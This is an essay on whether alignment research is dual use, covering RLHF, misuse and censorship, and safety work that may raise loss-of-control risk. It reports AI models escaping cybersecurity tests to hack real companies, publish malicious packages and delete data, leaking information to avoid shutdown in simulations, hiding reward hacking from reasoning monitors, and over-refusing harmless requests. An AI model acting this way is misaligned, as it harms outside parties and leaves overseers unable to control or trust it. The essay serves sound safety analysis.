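Christiano nevertheless thinks the harm was small, because training a model to imitate good examples works nearly as well and others would soon have adopted RLHF anyway. He made what he called a wild guess that his own work on RLHF and early language-model training at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent over those years and perhaps brought powerful AI closer by a few days. He also thinks holding RLHF back would have done harm, because people would have underestimated what AI systems could do, and progress would have come later but more abruptly. He compared keeping AI less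 useful for safety's sake to lobbying against a better tax code so that taxes hurt more and voters turn against them.

In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one unconvinced critic estimated that ChatGPT alone led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, by raising OpenAI's value and setting off a race between Google and Microsoft. The critic attributed at least half of this to RLHF. Anthropic was the only other laboratory that had set up the method for its own models, and many of its staff had come from the same team, so it was hard to argue that somebody else would soon have done it anyway.

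Christiano answered that ChatGPT succeeded because it was easy to access, OpenAI had trained it for conversation, and the public had not noticed how good language models had become. Comparisons between two OpenAI models, one fine-tuned on examples and the other trained with RLHF, showed only a modest difference. Another commenter objected that such comparisons measure typical answers to benign questions, while a large company worries about the worst thing its chatbot might say to someone provoking it.

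Microsoft's Bing chatbot became notorious in early 2023 for hostile replies, and commenters believed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. The critic took this as evidence that a chatbot needed RLHF to be a viable product. Others replied that Microsoft had trained it badly, since the chatbot repeated itself in ways that better models without RLHF did not. Nobody in the exchange knew for certain how Microsoft had trained it, so the case is weak evidence for either view.

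The two sides were closer than they first appeared. The critic estimated total AI investment for 2023 at $200 to $500 billion, which makes $10 billion an increase of 2 to 5 percent, a figure Christiano was willing to accept. Christiano then guessed that without the release of ChatGPT, powerful AI would arrive one to four weeks later. The critic guessed eight to sixteen weeks, because the new money would go more directly into general AI than most investment does, and because a race might have large effects that are hard to foresee. Both ranges are guesses by people who had argued about the question for years. They also omit the critic's main concern apart from speed, which was that more companies had joined the race and regulation would be harder to achieve.

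In the same discussion, Christiano conceded that most of the follow-up research RLHF was supposed to enable did not work well on models of GPT-3's size, so researchers could perhaps have waited until others developed the method. Christiano also conceded that safety-minded people might have done harm, but thought the better argument for this was their help in training large language models, rather than RLHF. Labeling only the technique would miss any harm from the same people's other work.

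Nielsen makes a broader argument that does not depend on how many weeks were lost because of ChatGPT. Nielsen argues that each improvement in alignment makes stronger systems acceptable to customers, governments and the media, which attracts money for the next improvement. Armies, intelligence agencies and criminals can then adapt the same techniques to systems with fewer ethical limits. Nielsen grants that alignment work reduces the danger of losing control, at least in the short term, but believes that many people doing it at OpenAI and Anthropic have made human extinction or something similarly bad more likely. Nielsen gives no estimate to support this serious charge, which also rests on a judgment that institutions will fail to keep up with AI. That judgment may be right, but the history of RLHF cannot establish it.

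Whether RLHF was dual use depends on what the term means. RLHF advanced alignment and capabilities together, as even its inventor, Christiano, accepts. The technique itself can also serve good and bad purposes, since the people rating the answers may be censors. Christiano and the critics disagree about whether RLHF was an important step towards dangerous AI, and calling it dual use doesn't settle that.

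### Inherent and instrumental dual use

Steiner also distinguishes inherent cases, where other people want the alignment benefit itself, from instrumental ones, where alignment needs the research only as a component. RLHF is inherent because companies want the alignment it provides. Robustness is instrumental. A researcher may study it as one part of a plan for safe AI, but someone else can use the method to make a model work in new domains and ignore the rest of the plan.

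Inherent dual use does not guarantee safety, because a method may work well enough to sell before it works well enough to trust. The defence of RLHF that Steiner mostly accepts rests on the presumption that if a way of shaping an AI's motives works well enough to make a dangerous system feasible, it also works well enough to make a good one, or nobody would have studied it for alignment. But by Christiano's own account, RLHF may sell before it can be trusted, since he expects it to meet difficulties with stronger systems that may or may not be fatal. He therefore denies that research on RLHF is automatically good for alignment, and wants each project to show that it addresses an important way in which AI could fail.

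Instrumental research lacks even this partial protection. People choose intermediate goals because they are useful for many ends, so other AI builders will tend to want the results too. Steiner worries more about work that helps create an entirely new ability than about work that makes existing products 5 percent better. Fewer AI builders want theoretical work on what it means for an AI to share human values, and Steiner would like that work to advance ahead of the practical engineering.

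A method's classification can change, since people can use alignment itself as a component. Steiner's example is AutoGPT, an early program that split a task into parts and gave each part to a language model. The program worked only because the model faithfully followed its instructions. Companies that hand AI research to teams of agents depend on the same faithfulness on a far larger scale. A method that began as inherent dual use, making one chatbot more obliging, can therefore become a component that an automated laboratory needs in order to work.

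## Can research that makes AI easier to direct increase misuse?

The term "dual use" fits methods that make AI easier to direct, because someone who wants to cause harm can use them directly. AI companies recognised this problem early. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) warned that making models better at following users' intentions "also makes them easier to misuse", for example to write convincing misinformation. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) described a method in which training feedback comes from a model applying written principles rather than from a person. It warned that any method that helps creators get the behaviour they intend also makes it easier to "train pernicious systems".

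### An argument from two catastrophes

Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung give the fullest version of the argument in *Misalignment or misuse?*. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that does practically all intellectual work much better than people, and they assume that it would pursue goals and could dominate humanity if it tried. A misaligned AGI would probably have reason to seek power, as Carlsmith argued, and might take over. An aligned AGI would pursue the goals of whoever controlled it, and those people could use it to subjugate everyone else.

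The second half of the argument depends on the claim that a would-be dictator needs an AI that will carry out a plan over many steps, and that an AI with goals of its own can't be relied on to do so. Alignment would therefore give the dictator an AI that reliably carries out such plans.

The philosopher Simon Friederich treated this as nearly true by definition, since a completely aligned AGI tries to do whatever its operators want. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung disagree. They argue that an AI is always aligned with some group, and if that group included every being whose interests matter morally, there would be no one outside it to harm. Alignment also comes in degrees. An AI might be aligned enough not to take over but too unreliable to carry out a dictator's plans. Conversely, it might obey one catastrophic order and still pursue power later.

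Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also distinguish static from dynamic alignment. An AI is statically aligned if its goals match people's goals now, even if the two later diverge. It is dynamically aligned if its goals change as theirs do. Static alignment offers less scope for misuse because a long plan with many revisions needs dynamic alignment. However, a statically aligned AI can become misaligned when people change their minds. They conclude that whether alignment work raises misuse risk is a "contingent empirical question" that depends on the techniques people use and cannot be settled by the meaning of "alignment".

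### What the techniques let people do

Research that makes AI easier to direct includes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), constitutional AI and direct preference optimization, a simpler relative of RLHF that trains a model directly on people's preferences. It also includes representation engineering, in which researchers identify the activity inside a network that corresponds to a trait such as honesty and can then strengthen or weaken that trait.

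Which techniques people can misuse depends on their access to the model. Anyone who can chat with a model can try a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around its safeguards. RLHF requires at least permission to train the model further, and representation engineering requires access to its internal workings. Outsiders gain all of this access when a company publishes a model's weights or somebody steals them. Nielsen cites work by the biologist Kevin Esvelt and colleagues, who spent only a few hundred dollars retraining an open model and made it far more helpful to someone seeking pandemic agents.

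Companies typically train models to be helpful, honest and harmless. Helpfulness and honesty make a model a better source of dangerous information, and harmlessness training is meant to counteract this. But Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that a model without much training in helpfulness or honesty would be much less dangerous in the first place.

Misuse by a model's designers is harder to prevent than misuse by its users, because designers can retrain the model whenever they like, and a government could force them to. This weakens the hope of aligning AGI with everybody, since its next owner could use the same techniques to give it narrower goals.

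An AGI that wanted to resist misuse might usually succeed, given its abilities. But few customers want an assistant that resists them, and safety researchers work on making AI "corrigible", meaning that it lets people correct or repurpose it. A corrigible AI is less likely to fight its operators when they find a flaw in its goals, but a thief could also give it new goals more easily.

Robustness research may largely avoid this tradeoff. It aims to keep a model's behaviour stable on unusual inputs, including jailbreaks, without giving anyone a new way to choose that behaviour. But if the model's goals are wrong, robustness makes them harder to change. Steiner's worry also still applies, because people building dangerous systems need robustness too.

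Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that some influential alignment techniques, to the extent that they work, probably raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, though they admit that this is speculative. Their evidence, which comes mostly from chatbots that people jailbreak or retrain, shows that alignment techniques often fail to prevent misuse. They acknowledge that this is different from making misuse more likely. Their claim that the techniques make misuse more likely rests on their argument that an unaligned AGI would be of little use to someone who wants to cause harm.

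They don't want researchers to abandon alignment. They recommend that alignment papers include a short dual-use assessment, and that safety evaluations cover misuse by a model's designers and by people who steal it, as well as by ordinary users. They also propose a research programme, "worst-case AI safety", to find ways to reduce the risk of a takeover without giving anyone fine-grained control over an AI's behaviour. One promising source of such methods is AI control, the study of how to keep a system from doing serious damage even if it is misaligned. For example, a monitor that stops a model from copying its own weights makes a takeover harder but doesn't make the model more obedient. Companies may have little commercial reason to pay for such work, since customers want models they can direct.

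### Censorship and political bias

People can misuse alignment techniques before AGI exists. In the slides for their ICML 2026 position paper, Ball and Hackemann claim that alignment methods are dual-use technologies that people are already using for censorship and manipulation.

They need a way to tell misuse from ordinary safeguards, because every alignment method suppresses or changes some output. They count a use as misuse if it violates internationally recognised human rights, such as freedom of expression, or serves a few powerful actors at the expense of users who cannot see or challenge the decision. The table gives their comparison of the methods, with an example of each from China.

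| Method | What it requires | How deep the change goes | Reported use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | Control of the whole training process, at very high cost | The model never learns what is missing | Companies remove "problematic" material and compile lists of sensitive keywords |
| Further training, such as RLHF | Access to the weights, at moderate to high cost | Lasting, though more training can undo it | The internet regulator requires 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must refuse, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party |
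| Hidden instructions and output filters | Access to the running system, at little cost | Shallow, and easy to change | The model Yi-large replaced an answer critical of Xi Jinping with a refusal after writing it |

Private owners can do the same. Elon Musk announced that he would "fix" answers he disagreed with from Grok, his company's chatbot, and its tone soon shifted. Ball and Hackemann trace the change to the system prompt, the hidden instructions that a model receives before a conversation. Some of the new instructions also led Grok to praise Hitler. A more precise alignment method might have produced the intended political slant without this side effect, which supports their warning that improving these methods also makes them more useful for propaganda.

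The examples are less conclusive about how much the alignment community is to blame. Alignment researchers did not invent keyword lists, and a government can censor AI just by banning foreign models, as China has done. Some Western models also give censored answers to prompts in Simplified Chinese, because state censorship has shaped the available training text. Refusal training is a better example of alignment research aiding censorship, because it uses methods that alignment researchers developed to stop models from helping people build bombs.

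Ball and Hackemann make three demands:

- **Verifiable alignment.** Public bodies should oversee how companies align their models. Where that is impossible, independent tests should measure political bias and suppressed information without the provider's help.
- **Model pluralism.** Users should be able to choose among competing providers, so that no company or country controls what people can learn from AI.
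- **Awareness.** Users should know that models may censor or manipulate, and researchers should discuss this danger sincerely in their papers.

Pluralism may conflict with measures against loss of control. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect competitive races between AI developers to increase both takeover and misuse risk, because such races reward reckless development. More providers would make it harder for a censor to control information, but could also make it harder for the industry to slow down.

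### Two replies

The first reply is that protection against misuse also depends on alignment. A company could try to leave the model as it is and use filters to block harmful requests and answers. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), by Ball, Goldwasser and others, shows that under standard cryptographic assumptions, there are models for which no efficient filter can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. This is a worst-case result, so filters may still catch most attacks in practice. But it is a reason to want a model that itself recognises and refuses harmful requests.

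Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional adapters*, tested whether one alignment method could reduce misuse and misalignment together. An adapter is a small set of added numbers that changes how a model behaves without retraining the whole model. They trained one adapter on about 18,000 documents, mostly stories and conversations, that illustrated Anthropic's written principles for its Claude models. They trained another on similar documents based on a handbook about careful work, which had no moral content. They subtracted the second adapter from the first to remove effects that came only from the documents' style.

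Neither set of documents contained jailbreaks, but the combined adapter made a small open model about 30 percentage points more likely to resist jailbreaks spread over several messages. In separate simulations where the model had access to email and could leak embarrassing information to reach its goal or avoid a shutdown, the adapter almost eliminated the leaks. It also made the model refuse more harmless requests and perform somewhat worse at coding and using tools.

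The adapter trained on the handbook alone had the opposite effect on misuse, making the model more willing to answer harmless requests and less able to resist jailbreaks. This fits the worry that training a model to work more diligently also makes it more helpful to attackers, although ordinary further training often weakens safeguards too.

These results support the first reply when the danger comes from users. They are less reassuring about designers, because whoever runs the model can turn down or remove the adapter. West and Aydin (2024) argue in *The AI Alignment Paradox* that better alignment may even help an adversary who wants to reverse it. Großmann (2026) explains in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that the more sharply a model separates good from bad, the easier it is to invert the distinction.

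Good judgment inside the model is also limited because the model often can't tell who is asking. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) studies this with a game between a defender and an attacker, in which one side's gain is the other's loss and an AI gives advice without knowing which of them will receive it. Großmann reports a result by Mattsson and colleagues that when an AI can't distinguish the two, any advice that fully helps the benign user also helps the malicious one. For example, an accurate report of a flaw in a company's server could help the company fix it or an attacker exploit it. The result applies best to fields such as cybersecurity, since most real conversations are not contests of this kind.

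The second reply is that an uncontrollable AI is dangerous no matter who has it. The philosopher Inchul Yum argued in 2024 that progress on alignment is likely to reduce safety overall, because it makes AI easier for malicious people to control. In *Is Alignment Unsafe?*, Kirk-Giannini replies that most of the good and bad outcomes Yum listed, such as better cancer detection and more surveillance, would come from general progress in AI whether or not anyone solved alignment. The list also left out a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, which alignment research is mainly supposed to prevent.

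Yum described misalignment as often harmless, with examples such as translation software garbling a name. Kirk-Giannini answers that people who fear a catastrophe are thinking of systems that competently pursue unintended goals. Neither a villain nor anyone else could direct such a system.

Kirk-Giannini's comparison can be written as a sum:

*change in expected harm = (change in the probability of a misalignment catastrophe × its harm) + (change in the probability of catastrophic misuse × its harm)*

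An alignment method improves safety if the total is negative compared with what would happen without it. Yum would need to show that the second term outweighs the first. Neither philosopher has measured either term, so the reply defeats Yum's argument but does not prove that alignment work is safe on balance.

### Why the two risks need separate entries

Two reviewers can agree about what a method does and still disagree about whether to call it dangerous, because they start with different estimates of the probability of a takeover. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a method cuts that probability by 40 percent but raises the probability of catastrophic misuse from 2 to 3 percent, and that the two outcomes would be equally bad. A reviewer who puts the starting probability of a takeover at 5 percent will expect it to fall to 3 percent. The combined figure then falls from 7 to 6 percent,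 so the method looks worthwhile. A reviewer who starts at 1 percent will see the combined figure rise from 3 to 3.6 percent.

A single label hides that agreement. It also groups projects with different effects. Corrigibility may lower loss-of-control risk but raise misuse risk, while Lowet and Kurzeja's adapter reduced both kinds of bad behaviour in their tests. Separate entries for each risk would let reviewers update one judgment without reopening the other, for instance if a company published a model's weights and misuse became easier.

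Such entries could go in existing impact statements. In its checklist, which *Policy Improvement using Language Feedback Models* (2024) reproduces, the NeurIPS machine-learning conference asks researchers to consider harms from a technology that works as intended, from one that gives incorrect results, and from misuse. But Ball and Hackemann cite an analysis of NeurIPS 2020 statements that found most authors engaged superficially, and they criticise ICML for accepting a stock sentence in many cases.

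Even a thoughtful statement may cover only one risk. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026), which describes a way to make models follow instructions more closely, warns that the method could also make them more likely to follow harmful ones. Its authors did not release their trained models, which limits direct misuse of them, but others can still apply the published method. The statement does not discuss what might happen if people gave a more obedient model too much independence.

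*Constitutional AI* comes closer to recording misuse and unintended failure separately. After warning about pernicious systems, it adds that reducing the need for human feedback makes it easier to deploy systems that people have not thoroughly tested and observed, and that these could fail in unforeseen ways.

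## How can safety research raise loss-of-control risk?

Safety research could make it more likely that people lose control of AI in at least five ways:

- It makes people willing to give AI systems more independence, because it fixes a fault that had put them off or because it wrongly reassures them.
- A test of dangerous abilities does harm while it is running.
- Writing about misaligned AI enters training data, and later models learn from it.
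- Training meant to improve a model's behaviour teaches the model to hide what it does.
- Tools for automating alignment research also speed up research on capabilities.

Withholding a paper does not prevent harm from a badly isolated test, because tests and training runs can do harm even if nobody publishes them. Publication matters more for essays, which usually have to be published before they reach other companies' training data. Researchers have observed tests that damaged outside systems, training data that changed a model's choices, and penalties that made misbehaviour harder to detect. It is still conjecture that any of these could lead to a loss of control.

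### Making AI seem safe enough to deploy

People closely supervise an unreliable AI system or don't use it at all. Safety research can make the system reliable enough for people to use it or to supervise it less. The AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel gives the example of a house-cleaning robot, which nobody would put in their home until developers could get it to do what the householder wants. Garfinkel finds this encouraging, because companies must solve part of the alignment problem before they have a product.

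The example can also support the more worrying conclusion that a method could, like RLHF, help sell products without being reliable enough for stronger systems. But the history of RLHF offers little evidence on whether people supervise a system less closely when it behaves well.

Safety work can also give people false reassurance. When a company releases a major model, it usually publishes a system card, which describes the tests it ran and their results. After reading the card for Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist asked whether a company that had released a deceptive model by mistake would have published anything different. The writer strongly doubted that Claude was deceptive, but very little of this doubt came from evidence in the card. A deceptive model could pass the tests, and so could a model with brittle alignment, which behaves well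 until someone tries to get around its training.

This is a good argument that a clean audit result is weak evidence, but it doesn't show that the result does harm. An uninformative audit raises the risk only if it makes a company less careful than it would have been without one. A company under commercial pressure might have released the model anyway, knowing even less about it, so the size of the effect is a guess. But Anthropic has since confirmed, through tests that went wrong, that its own audits can miss serious misalignment.

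### Tests that reach the outside world

Developers test whether a new model could carry out a cyberattack because they need to know how dangerous it is. In 2026, several of these tests reached real companies. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that some of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Anthropic then searched its records and described three cases on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It found a fourth in August. A wider search of about 481 million records found no others as severe.

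All four cases came from "capture the flag" exercises, in which Claude had to retrieve a secret piece of text from a target machine in a fictional scenario. The instructions did not specify which systems Claude was allowed to attack. They said it had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had left the connection open. As is normal in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards against cyberattacks that Anthropic builds into its products.

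Claude Mythos 5 went furthest. It set out to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. This required an email address, which in turn required a phone number. The model tried to use credentials for online payment services and looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a number. When this failed, it found a free email service that PyPI had not blocked, registered an account and published three versions of the package. Fifteen systems installed it, and one leaked credentials that the model used to get into a security company's database.

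Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into unrelated accounts after concluding that it was working on a replica of the entire internet. It stopped when it realised that the internet was real, but in reruns it usually carried on, so it may have stopped the first time only by luck. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task.

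In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, since Claude had apparently believed that its targets were part of a simulation. Anthropic withdrew this explanation in its September assessment. Its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from points midway through the incident and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5, which saw single pieces of the original evidence without the preceding work, were much more likely to recognise that a system was real. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue, and that it was reckless about causing harm in order to finish its task. Anthropic was judging its own models, but it has agreed to give METR, an independent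 evaluation group, wide access for an investigation.

Other developers had similar accidents. Meta and Google both confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and the Indian Express in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes another case, which the UK AI Security Institute had reported on 4 August. The testers had given Mythos 5 internet access on purpose, rather than through a faulty connection, and it took a series of unauthorised actions.

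The experiments harmed outside companies before anyone published anything. It is much less clear that they made a loss of control more likely. According to Anthropic, its models kept trying to solve the exercises, did not hide what they had done and did not work with other agents. People could still switch them off. On the scale proposed by Stix and colleagues, this is closer to deviation than to strict loss of control. Anthropic also believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four of its incidents, which makes them a stronger reason to improve laboratories than to run fewer tests.

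The accidents also exposed an existing fault. Anthropic's pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe, because the company had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. In an exercise of this kind that Anthropic has since built, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about how far these results apply to the real world, because the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly in this case, that their surroundings were simulated.

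One of the company's new safeguards, a monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the event, had a similar weakness. It would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. Monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught such behaviour. A company that had relied on the first monitor alone would have had the kind of false assurance that nostalgebraist described.

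Anthropic published the whole Mythos 5 transcript so that others could study it. Outsiders can now check the company's interpretation, but the transcript can also end up in the text collected to train new models.

### Writing that later models learn from

Language models first learn by predicting text, mostly from the web, in a stage called pretraining. The text includes science fiction about murderous computers and research papers about AI systems that deceive their makers. A model that has learned to predict such behaviour from AI may behave that way itself when told that it is an AI assistant. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

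In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues report what they describe as the first controlled study of the idea. They trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words), and varied what the models read about AI. The baseline model read ordinary web text. For the filtered model, the researchers removed most discussion of AI and unfriendly portrayals of other non-human minds, together about 9% of the text. The other two models read the ordinary text plus millions of synthetic documents, equal to about 1% of the total, that imitated research papers, news articles, textbook chapters and science fiction. One model's documents showed AI systems choosing a harmful action when the stakes were high, and the other's showed them choosing the right one.

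The test had 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering two actions. The misaligned action, such as avoiding a shutdown or acquiring resources, was always useful for a wide range of goals. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own. The synthetic documents covered 2,671 of the situations. The researchers held back the other 1,503 to see whether the models would apply what they had learned to new cases. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before any further training.

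| What the model read | Situations in the synthetic documents | Held-back situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with little about AI | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

Documents about misaligned AI raised the share by six percentage points but made no difference in the held-back situations. To get this increase, the researchers added about 5 billion tokens of these documents in pretraining, as much text as 250,000 papers of 20,000 tokens each. The filtered model improved more, and its improvement carried over to the held-back situations. But the filter removed news and novels along with safety research, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from removing safety research.

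Tice and colleagues then imitated the further training that commercial models go through, using about two million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. After this training, the model that had been trained on documents about misaligned AI throughout pretraining made fewer misaligned choices than the baseline. They suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target. But the harm could survive the further training if the documents came late in pretraining. The benefit of documents about aligned AI also lasted. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on them chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, against 34% for the baseline.

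The models were small and answered multiple-choice questions. Pretraining was too expensive to repeat for each condition, so the results don't show how much the outcomes vary by chance. The answers show what a model predicts an AI assistant would do, which may differ from what a far more capable agent does in the middle of a task.

If the effect holds in larger models, avoiding discussion of misaligned AI is still a poor remedy. Adding good examples to the training data worked much better than removing bad ones, and lowered scores on general tests of ability by only two to four points. Many of the good examples describe an AI that considers the misaligned action and rejects it, so they cover the same dangers as a safety paper. Tice and colleagues published their synthetic documents, including those about misaligned AI, because they think anyone who wants a misaligned model has simpler ways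 to make one.

Detailed writing about how people monitor a model's reasoning could help a model work out when somebody is watching. Such writing could be dangerous even if the model had learned only good habits from its reading, because the model could use the information to evade control. The case for withholding it is therefore stronger than the case for withholding stories about hostile machines.

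The further training also slightly increased misaligned choices in the model trained on documents about aligned AI. Tice and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between those documents, which dealt with deception and power-seeking, and the safety examples in the further training, which dealt mostly with misuse, such as requests for dangerous information.

### Training that hides misbehaviour

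Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers check it for signs of trouble, often using another model. Among other things, they look for reward hacking, in which a model takes a shortcut that earns a high score without doing the task properly. For example, a coding model might alter the tests its program is supposed to pass. Developers who see a model planning this may be tempted to penalise the plan. The model can then avoid the penalty by giving up the shortcut, or by taking it without writing about it.

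Google ran into this problem in a small training run that was not part of any product. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) explains that a penalty for shortcuts mistakenly covered the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent, while signs of hacking in the model's solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The penalty probably caused this change, because in a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often.

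If the signs of shortcuts in the solutions are a fair guide to how many the model took, by the end it was taking about four times as many that its reasoning didn't mention. A developer who read only the reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking. The reasoning still mentioned nearly two thirds of the shortcuts, so reading it had become less reliable but was still somewhat useful.

The result agrees with earlier experiments. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* reported that penalising "bad thoughts" did not stop most misbehaviour and led models to hide their intent. Two companies have now seen the effect, one of them unintentionally. Both saw models take shortcuts on training tasks, and it is an extrapolation to say that a model would learn to conceal plans to escape human control.

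That step is plausible because training often rewards only what people can observe. *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, a talk published by the safety organisation FAR.AI, explains the difficulty this creates with scheming, in which a model deceives people in pursuit of its own goals. Training against scheming may produce a truthful model, or one that acts truthfully because it recognises a test. These models can behave identically, so a developer may not know which one training has produced.

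The danger may not be large, mainly because developers can often avoid it by leaving the written reasoning out of the penalty. Google cites its accident as a reason to do this. Avoiding the danger this way depends on people setting up training correctly every time, and Google's mistake is evidence that they don't. But any harm came from the training run, and publishing the figures gave other developers a reason to check their own runs.

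### Automated alignment research

Skilled alignment researchers are scarce, so AI companies want to hand some alignment research to AI agents. If an agent can make a model more honest by proposing a training method, trying it and measuring the result, it could perhaps make a model better at programming in the same way.

In August 2026, Anthropic published a detailed test of such agents, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner). The agents worked on ten alignment failures, including deception, power-seeking and sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth). For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method and used it to train a small open model for about half an hour on a single chip. A separate evaluator then scored the model on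 several public tests. The agents could see one another's scores and code before trying again. Methods that significantly reduced the model's general abilities didn't count.

The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score on deception, while human researchers closed 20%.

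The comparison with human researchers gives the agents an advantage. Chen and colleagues asked 28 experienced researchers for ideas on seven of the failures and gave them up to eight hours each, but the researchers could not revise an idea after seeing how it performed. The agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it partly reflects luck. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the result as evidence that agents can supply many promising methods for people to refine. The agents were still far cheaper, at about $4 an hour against $150 for a researcher. Giving them a human idea to start from made no difference to how well they did.

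Someone could replace the deception tests in this procedure with programming tests and keep almost everything else. An earlier Anthropic experiment measured success by a model's performance on a task. Its agents recovered 97% of a performance gap after 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. Recovering 100% would have meant matching a model trained on the correct answers.

Alignment researchers aren't necessarily speeding up capabilities research by much, because AI companies have strong commercial reasons to automate their own work and are already doing so. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, compared with 23% in March. A study of automated alignment may add a useful design, or evidence that the approach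 works, but much of the progress in automating research would have happened without it. Publication matters more for this risk than for the risk from a badly isolated test, because a company that reads the study can copy the design.

Completing more tasks also doesn't necessarily speed up research as a whole. OpenAI has reported 3.1 agent workdays for each human workday, but eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measures how much work the company hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. People still decide what needs doing. Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although agents were automating some parts of it with people still involved.

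A more serious worry is that automation will help some kinds of research more than others. Chen and colleagues chose failures with public tests partly because this makes automation safer, since researchers can test whether a method works instead of trusting the agent's own account. Harder alignment problems, such as how to supervise a system more capable than its supervisors, have no such test, so an agent's mistakes could go unnoticed. Much capabilities research is easier to score, because researchers can check whether a program runs. If agents speed up whatever people can score, capabilities may advance faster than the hardest parts of alignment, even if both groups of researchers use the same agents.

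The opposite could also happen for particular failures, since the agents used few resources to reduce deception and power-seeking in small models. OpenAI's figures suggest that the gains will be uneven within capabilities research too. Its agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. Monitoring training runs is useful to both safety and capabilities researchers, since experiments on honesty and programming need much the same monitoring.

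## Can the balance between safety gains and capability gains be measured?

Much of the research that could raise loss-of-control risk also makes AI safer in some way, so several researchers have proposed comparing the two effects. A method that made models much more honest but hardly more capable would then look better than one that did the reverse. The comparison requires a measure of safety, a measure of capabilities and a way to weigh one against the other, and researchers disagree about all three.

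### Measuring both effects of a method

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, proposed that safety researchers report how their methods affect both safety and general capabilities, such as accuracy on typical tasks and reasoning about typical problems. They call a rise in these capabilities a "capabilities externality" when it is a side effect of work aimed at safety.

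They don't regard greater capabilities as good or bad in themselves. A more intelligent model can avoid more accidents, but it can also do more damage if it has harmful goals or a malicious owner. Knowledge and quick thinking don't make models honest or kind, and the same is true of people. So if a safety method also makes a model more capable, a better score on a safety test doesn't show that the method reduced overall risk.

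Hendrycks and Mazeika ask researchers to measure how much a method improves a safety metric, and then how much it affects measures that usually correlate with general capabilities, such as accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, or the points an agent earns in Atari video games. If two methods improve a model's safety score equally but one also makes the model more capable, they prefer the method that leaves capabilities unchanged, because its benefit is clearer. They ask researchers to at least improve the balance between safety and capabilities, and suggest that cautious researchers avoid capability gains altogether.

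Hendrycks and Mazeika's main example is anomaly detection, which means detecting inputs unlike those a model was trained on. A model that reads X-rays, for instance, should flag a photograph of a cat. They plotted the accuracy of image models against how well the models detected anomalies. More accurate models were generally better detectors, so a team could improve detection just by building a more accurate model. But some methods improved detection with little gain in accuracy, which made a model safer than others that were equally capable.

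Truthfulness is a harder case because it combines accuracy, calibration and honesty. A model is accurate if it gives right answers, calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, and honest if it asserts only what it holds to be true. A model that learns more chemistry will give more truthful answers about chemistry, but this is ordinary progress in capabilities. Hendrycks and Mazeika therefore advise safety researchers to work on calibration and honesty. They add that training a model on users' preferences, for example in summaries or code, also tends to make it more capable, because users prefer smarter assistants. Hendrycks and Mazeika would rather have models learn lasting human values, such as friendship and knowledge.

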